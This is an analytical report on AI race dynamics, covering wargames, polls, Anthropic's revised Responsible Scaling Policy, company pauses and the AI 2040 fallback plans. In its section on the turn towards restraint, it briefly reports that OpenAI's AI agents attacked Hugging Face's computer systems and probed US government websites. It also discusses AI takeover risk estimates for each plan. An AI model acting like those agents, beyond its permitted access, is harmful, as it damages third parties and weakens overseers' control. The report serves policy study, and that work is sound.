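In a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they develop ever more powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had 20 or more. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

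Players usually ended up racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count, but they say that companies "almost always" raced each other when all research was public. In most games, governments also raced indirectly by funding companies, buying from them or partnering with them. The two governments competed directly in "a large minority" of games.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. In almost all games, the facilitator also gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team delayed, although many players knew about the risks. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members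 work on those risks.

Concern about AI evidently didn't stop people from racing once they were on a team, but the game encouraged them to race. It gave each team victory conditions and was, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit, implicitly zero-sum, so some players may have just been trying to win. The facilitators had also helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

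The larger problem is that every group played in race-like conditions, so nobody can tell how much the idea of a race contributed to players' decisions to race. A fairer test would keep the rules the same and vary the briefing. Half the groups would hear that the rival government was determined to win, and the other half that it was undecided. If the second half reached more agreements, expectations would be part of the reason players race.

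### The missing experiment

No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether describing AI development as a race, or changing people's view of the chances of a treaty, affects their support for restraint. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries, but it tested which features of regulation people prefer.

The nearest thing is several years old. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, researchers told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three messages:

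- a national security official's call for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- a warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

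The call to stay ahead of China did little to change people's answers. Only the message with the Musk quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking version gave the same warning without that effect, so the result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

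So the warning about the race, if anything, made people favour restraint more, and encouraging the race didn't make them favour it less. That is mildly reassuring, but even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that claim, which is the one that worries critics of fallback plans. GovAI also asked people how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on various problems. Average answers ranged from 40 per cent, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy, to 48 per cent, for making AI systems share human values. Nobody tested whether raising or lowering those estimates would change what people wanted.

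The missing experiment would be easy to run on the public. Researchers could tell one group that experts think a treaty with China is likely, tell a second that experts think it is unlikely, and give a third a summary of a fallback plan. They would then ask all three groups whether they would support a pause if China joined, whether they would support one if it didn't, and how hard the government should try to negotiate. Detecting a drop in support from 67 to 62 per cent would take about 1,400 people in each group, which a polling company could afford. The same test would be much harder to run on officials, whose answers matter more.

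### What Americans tell pollsters

In polls, most Americans support restraints on AI despite years of talk about a race. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of adults held that view, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

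The answers are less clear when a question mentions the risk of falling behind. In a Politico poll that month, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Because these polls asked different people different questions, the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China.

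Many people want AI to be safe and also want America to lead in it. Most voters in a March 2025 survey by Swartz's company, Change Research, supported maintaining America's lead, and most also supported stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive. Trump's voters care more than others about staying ahead. They may have adopted this view from him or already held it.

Expecting advanced AI doesn't seem to make people resigned to it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, 67 per cent thought superhuman AI would be developed, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The people who knew most about what AI can already do were more likely than those who knew least to expect superhuman AI (77 per cent against 54) and to want strong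 regulation. If expecting the technology led to resignation, the better-informed group should have been less likely to want strong regulation, unless knowledge of AI hides the effect by making people more worried. This is only indirect evidence about fallback plans, because someone can expect superhuman AI eventually and still think a treaty has a good chance.

A voter might support a pause that China joined but oppose one that it ignored, and a simple question about "a pause" doesn't distinguish between the two.

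Chinese people are much keener on AI than Americans are. In a survey reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54 per cent of people in China embraced greater use of it, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. Yet *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Beijing has little need to calm public fears before speeding up AI development, but the public might also accept an agreement to regulate it.

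### Which came first, the talk or the race?

Governments may talk about a race because they are in one. China announced its AI ambitions in 2017, before most of the American alarm, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. On this view, race talk describes the competition and would fade if the competition did.

Some evidence suggests that belief in a race came before action. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers in 2021 and 2022 shifted from worrying about the misuse of AI in general to worrying that China might reach AGI first, and the chip controls of October 2022 followed. Axios reported that Biden's senior officials privately told its reporters that keeping China from winning mattered most. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than speeches. But real Chinese progress could have led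 officials to this belief, and they also had military reasons to restrict chips.

In at least one case, Sacks cited the race to justify a decision that Trump had already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

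To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which race talk changed while the rival's efforts stayed the same. An election or a widely read essay might provide one. If talk drives racing, spending and secrecy should increase afterwards even if the rival does nothing new. If racing drives talk, the rival's efforts should increase first, and the talk should die down when intelligence shows that the rival has slowed. In the missile gap case, Kennedy kept enlarging the American force after the intelligence had improved.

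China may provide the next test. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear to be racing but might feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Signs of this would include tighter secrecy and new controls on technology. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which may be one such sign, although the stated reason was security.

Even if China began to sprint, it would be hard to tell whether American speeches were the cause, because Beijing could also be reacting to the models and data centres that Americans were building at the same time. The best evidence would be records of the decision showing whether the officials who argued for a sprint cited what Americans had said or what they had built, but such records may stay secret for decades. An earlier clue would come if an American president stopped talking about winning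 while American companies kept investing as before. If Chinese efforts then slowed, the talk had probably helped drive them.

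## What followed when AI companies made safety commitments depend on competitors?

AI companies have published rules that state how their own caution depends on what competitors do. These rules are easier to connect to specific decisions than speeches about a race are. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the best known of them, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had said it would pause rather than build models it couldn't make safe, but it now said it couldn't promise to pause alone.

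Anthropic is a leading developer, its competitors read the policy closely, and it made the change because it expected that some of them would not hold back. If such a document can prevent companies from coordinating, the damage should have been visible during the rest of 2026.

### The promise and its exception

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

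The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

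Many people overlooked the exception, partly because of what Anthropic's employees told them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One employee had scolded a critic for doubting that the policy clearly set out the conditions for a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

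### What version 3 changed

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate AI research, for instance, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own development work, and published reports on the risks. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. It says developers should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

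Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out that it changed the starting point for future ones. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Both rules depend on competitors, but they can lead to opposite results when companies can't see much of what each other is doing. Two companies with the old rule would both hold back until one saw the other racing. With the new rule, they would race until one saw good evidence that the other was holding back.

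### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contained the same sentence in February, so the company gave up its promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

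Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

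The collective action argument works only if the careful developer improves everyone else's behaviour enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of its four competitors has a 2.5 per cent chance. The total risk is then about 10.5 per cent. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 9.6 per cent. But if the competitors lose the benefit of its research and example, and their risk rises to 3 per cent each, the total rises to 11.5 per cent. Stopping increases the total risk if each competitor's risk rises above about 2.7 per cent.

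A company can't easily measure that influence and has a financial interest in believing it is large. Several competitors could each believe they were the careful one and use the same argument to keep going.

### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, these are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the rate of AI progress.

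| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it can |
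| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise comes closest to "we will pause if you do". It applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to block it.

None of the promises to delay covers a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not, which fairly describes the industry. In April Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Karnofsky saw the appendix as a statement of intentions and did not expect it to make much difference either way. He worried that a stricter version could force a damaging pause that nobody thought useful, because Anthropic often can't tell what its competitors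 are doing.

### Was Anthropic the first to defect?

Karnofsky published a long defence of the new policy on the day it came out. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but he addressed the main objections directly.

One criticism was that Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky replied that the company had not said it would go ahead whatever the risk, and that he wouldn't want it to build a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause seemed realistic. But he didn't think the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning.

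A competitor that only wants to exploit someone else's pause does fit the prisoner's dilemma, since its best outcome is to race while others pause. Karnofsky may have had in mind a competitor that would rather race even if everyone else offered to stop too, which game theorists call deadlock. No promise by Anthropic could bring such a company to an agreement, so withdrawing the promise would lose nothing. But if the competitors would hold back once they trusted Anthropic, withdrawing it could do real harm. Karnofsky declined to name the companies he meant, which makes his claim hard to check.

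Another objection was that regulators would take companies less seriously. Karnofsky thought the effect was unclear. Regulators might conclude that the companies' safety recommendations were empty, since the companies didn't plan to follow them unless competitors did too. Or they might conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were largely true, and he saw little value in keeping a policy that hid them.

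He also defended the timing, arguing that a company that dropped its promise only when the promise began to hurt would teach others that safety commitments last until they become inconvenient. He thought the old policy was already doing damage, because everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a model dangerous could force the company to stop. He believed the company's judgements had been reasonable, but he had felt pressure to find models safe. He also doubted that a pause would convince others of the danger. With the evidence still ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire.

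Williams and Freund began with a somewhat negative view of version 3 and came to accept much of this reasoning. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to deal with the collective action problem. They did not expect the same effect if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic had done less than its own reasoning required.

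Mowshowitz was harsher, although he thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. He thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Anthropic was also now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first, whereas the old exception applied when somebody else was doing so. He wrote that "endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences," and predicted that others would be less willing to make sacrifices for safety as a result.

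Mowshowitz's post contains some evidence that the belief behind this expectation effect was spreading. It quotes the AI researcher known as davidad, who wrote that voluntary commitments had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards a multilateral agreement, but that this was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, endorsed the point. Neither needed version 3 to reach that view, though. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and he said that pessimism about regulation was old news by the time version 3 came out. The policy was at least partly a result of low expectations, whatever effect it then had on other people's expectations.

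### Escape clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind made its caution depend on other companies before Anthropic did. In February 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took nearly the same approach a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because people had expected more of Anthropic.

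In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is more like the exception in version 2 of Anthropic's policy than like version 3, because OpenAI keeps its requirements until a competitor's release justifies lowering them.

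All three companies therefore had some kind of escape clause before February 2026. A competitor that already knew this learned less from version 3 than the headlines suggested, although it did learn that an apparent promise to pause was gone.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. By early December 2026, no company seems to have publicly cited version 3 as a reason to weaken its commitments. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company can weaken a rule without naming the competitor that made it easier. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, which will make changes easier to spot but won't show why companies made them.

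### The turn towards restraint

In July 2026, OpenAI halted development of its models after a swarm of its AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

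The statement starts from the same premise as version 3, that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had taken this as a reason to drop a promise in February, but in July the signatories took it as a reason to ask governments for help. They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan had defended version 3 by saying that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models. Evidently people can believe that no company will stop alone without giving up on a joint stop.

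The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, as did a co-founder of Google DeepMind. This is some evidence against deadlock, at least among the people who run the research, although signing a statement is easy. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. His reason recalls the models of public information.

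Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought extra time had become more useful. In 2023 researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models because the models they had were too weak, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

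The two reasons were that Amodei had come to think that racing was more dangerous and that delay was worth more. Either change lowers the trust threshold, even if he trusted competitors no more than before.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's clause about competitors did not prevent either halt. But both followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence of how the company would behave if the danger were less public.

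Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on 23 November Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development. He suggested measuring them by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to require safeguards before each further step. They did not propose stopping AI development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

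Amodei published his second essay the same day. He outlined legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous models, and make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. This partly addressed Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

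### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files needed to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

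Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, disagreed. Using a model, they estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

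A different measure may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the forecasters estimate that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the first delay would grow to about two months and the second to between three and a half and five months. These estimated delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

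If the estimate for the training run is right, the delay is also a weak signal, because a company set on winning could give up two or three days of progress to look responsible. The commercial cost of releasing the model late may be larger, though. Roger Dearnaley also pointed out, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety at the same time.

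The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback comes after a pause and an attempt at a deal, whereas Anthropic gave up a promise in advance in case others didn't hold back.

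### How much did version 3 matter?

In April Mowshowitz promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay to one training run probably doesn't meet that test. Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Whether he was wrong depends on whether the delay is better measured as six weeks or as two to three days.

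The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the charge, that Version 3 would make coordination unthinkable. A leading developer published the policy, which assumed that some competitors would not hold back. Within five months the developer's chief executive had signed a call for tools to slow the whole industry, and within ten months its main American competitor had proposed common limits.

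Version 3 may still have made coordination less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an 80 per cent chance of calls for coordination by December if version 3 did no harm, and a 40 per cent chance if it did a lot of harm. After seeing those calls, someone who began with even odds between the two should put the chance that it did a lot of harm at one in three, which is lower than before but far from negligible. Companies can also call for coordination without achieving it. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed different limits on the same day, and neither has made a binding agreement with the other to slow down.

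The summer's accidents make the policy's effect even harder to isolate. They frightened people at several companies and might have produced the same calls for restraint under any version of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic had kept its old promise, it might have paused sooner and brought others along, or it might have used its exception and discredited such promises. Anthropic might also have helped by openly admitting that no company could keep AI safe alone, much as the employees argued in July.

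The training delay is a small test of the prediction behind the change, Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic's competitors see a pause as an opportunity. He will have been right if they use the weeks until January to speed up. If one of them instead delays a large training run of its own and cites Anthropic's example, it will be harder to argue that a company achieves nothing by stopping on its own.

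## Should researchers publish plans for a world without a pause?

A company can delay its own training run, as Anthropic did, but the researchers who write most fallback plans can only give advice. They disagree about whether advice for a world without a pause does more good than harm. Much of the argument now concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The scenario recommends an agreement between the United States and China but also describes what might happen without one.

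### Plan A and the alternatives

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president has to choose a policy in 2029. Under Plan A, the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres, and stop all new training until they have better ways of checking on each other. When development resumes, companies publish nearly all their research, and the two governments slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040 instead of 2030.

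The table shows Plan A and the other options, with estimates from a supplement to the scenario, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Five of the six authors estimated how likely each plan was to happen. The last column is based on one author's median estimates, Eli Lifland's, of the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with goals nobody intended.

| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens | Risk of AI takeover |
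|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 28% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | No separate estimate | No estimate |

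Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and they vary between sources. The summary of Kokotajlo's July interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, with about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if that happens. How the plans rank matters more than the exact figures. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely and much worse than Plan A.

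Kokotajlo says a president could start with Plan B, C or D, or fall back on one of them after talks fail. In the short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. Readers who want to prevent that failure can therefore see that the United States would have to allow verification.

Plan A also contains a fallback. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore proposes that China put its new data centres in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them. A country that broke the deal would lose the computing power it had gained under it. This is meant to produce the insurance effect, but one critic doubted that Canadian voters would welcome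 thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because they would be easy to destroy.

### Why recommend something so unlikely?

Kokotajlo thinks it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project also considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

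The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, gives two further reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). First, the plan sets a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or scrapping safety rules to beat China, voters can ask whether the proposal would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's. The second reason comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready determines what happens next. Mowshowitz compares this with the covid pandemic. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected the Trump administration to pay out trillions of dollars in cash, and better plans written that month would have been extremely valuable.

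Writing a detailed scenario also exposes bad ideas. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors often wrote up something they liked and then found that it contradicted another part of the plan.

But a frightened president could adopt Plan B as easily as Plan A. The authors worry that someone could carry out Plan B's sabotage without its slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with those of an early conflict. Being ready for a crisis is a good reason to publish Plan A, which they prefer, but a weaker reason to publish Plan B in detail.

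### Three objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objects to plans that predate AI 2040, in which people worried about AI intended to build a world-changing AI without wide consent. He thinks these plans made the idea seem normal and spread it to others. Before the race began, he argues, these people could instead have admitted that they might never learn to make AI safe, and gathered money and allies for a pause.

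Another participant in that discussion replied that worried researchers had done several of the things on the list, and that it is hard to rally people against a race before there is one. Wei Dai was also criticizing people who wanted to build the technology, while most people who write fallback plans would rather nobody built it yet. The criticism applies best to Plan C, in which a company eventually hands its research over to AI systems without asking the rest of the world.

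Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French think tank, thinks political will is what is missing. By his count, about 40 members of the US Congress, some 7 per cent, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He criticises the framework of Plans A to D for treating political will as fixed, when raising it could be the most useful thing to do. He acknowledges that his think tank does the kind of advocacy he wants more people to fund.

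Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers Plan S, the shutdown. He called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But he doubts that Plan A would work, because people relying on AI to solve alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to shut development down.

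The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown, and said in a discussion of the scenario that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research completed. This is also a forecast that an agreement will fail, so supporters of a shutdown can make the same complaint about Plan A that the project's allies might make about Plan C. Alexander's precedents for how long such deals last are mixed. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, but the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, which would be long enough for either plan to do a lot of good.

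### What an honest forecaster owes readers

One defence of fallback plans is that people need to know how likely an agreement is. In the words of one critic of pausing, "if we cannot pause, then I desire to believe that we cannot pause". Researchers who hid their pessimism to keep up morale would also lose the trust that makes their warnings useful.

Researchers can be honest without publishing every forecast they make or putting the gloomiest one in the headline, but pretending to expect a treaty would be dishonest. If they say a treaty is unlikely, they should be equally frank that the fallback might well end in disaster.

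In an assurance game, a forecast of either a pause or a race could come true if both governments believed it. No think tank has that much influence, but an author can avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional. "A deal is unlikely unless Washington accepts inspectors" can be just as honest as "a deal is unlikely", and officials can see from it what a deal would require.

Agreements also need backup plans, because a pause may cover only some countries, or last six months when researchers had hoped for ten years. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and some researchers would save up their results until it ended. Even under Plan A, Alexander reports, about 1.5 per cent of existing chips would probably escape the inspectors. Plan A calculates that a country with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments need such calculations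 to decide how long a deal is safe.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* points out that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any is false. If each condition were 90 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the plan would have a 43 per cent chance of working. Three separate plans, each with that chance of success, would give an 82 per cent chance that at least one worked. But this assumes that the plans don't interfere with one another, and critics of fallback plans believe they do.

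### Does the objection hold for AI 2040?

A published plan can do harm through the expectation effect only if influential people read it, come to think an agreement is less likely, and act on that belief. Publishing it does net harm only if that harm outweighs the plan's benefits.

Influential people pay attention to this group's work. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. It is less clear whether they read the fallbacks. Mowshowitz expected most people to know *AI 2040* only from a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) focused on the slowdown and the deal. The pessimistic odds are in a supplement, which few busy officials are likely to open. One reader in an online discussion doubted that the main text would persuade politicians, because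 much of it was "too 'out there'".

Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, had set out an earlier version of the framework for a different audience the year before. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) appeared on a forum for alignment researchers. Some of its readers probably work at AI companies, where they could help carry out Plans C and D.

The document could raise or lower readers' estimates of the chance of a treaty. A reader who thought a treaty about as likely as not would become more pessimistic after seeing the document's estimate of 3 to 15 per cent. A reader who thought it impossible might become more hopeful after seeing how inspections could work. Many of the objections Mowshowitz collected were that America or China would never agree, which people probably believed before they opened the document. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive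 behaviour in AI, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was the best available. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read it.

Greenblatt's work shows that a low estimate of a plan's chances can change what someone recommends, but doesn't always. His 2025 article advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, partly because of how likely he thought each plan was. If many researchers had followed that advice, pessimism about an agreement would have drawn effort away from pursuing one. Nine months later, he co-wrote AI 2040. He still thought Plan A was unlikely to happen, but considered it worth pushing for.

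Whether publication does more harm than good depends on how good the fallback plan is, and the authors disagree more about that than about Plan A. By Lifland's median estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving from D to C lowers it by 15. A document that made Plan C three points more likely, at the expense of D, but made Plan A one point less likely would therefore do about as much good as harm.

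Greenblatt puts the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D, 20 per cent under Plan C and 19 per cent under Plan A. On those figures, Plan C is nearly as safe as the treaty in Plan A, and a good version of it would be worth publishing even if it greatly discouraged work on the treaty. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90 per cent under Plan D and about 70 per cent under Plan C, so on his figures much more would be lost if a fallback distracted people from Plan A. These comparisons are rough because the estimates answer slightly different questions for each plan.

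### Who could be working on an agreement instead?

The diversion effect does harm only if the people who write fallbacks could have worked on an agreement instead.

The AI Futures Project's staff became known for a forecast of a race, then spent most of a year on a plan to prevent one. They also work on fallbacks. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, AI 2040's lead author, wrote a draft guide to what a responsible company should do under Plan C. They published it as a supplement to Plan A, so readers of the treaty plan could also find advice for a world without a treaty.

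The nearest thing to a measurement is an estimate, cited by Segerie, that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would like the ratio to be closer to one to one. The estimate comes from an advocacy group, and it doesn't separate work on agreements from work on fallbacks. The people who drafted MIRI's treaty count as researchers, while a lobbyist who asks companies to adopt better safeguards during a race counts as an advocate. Nobody seems to have counted how many people are working towards each outcome.

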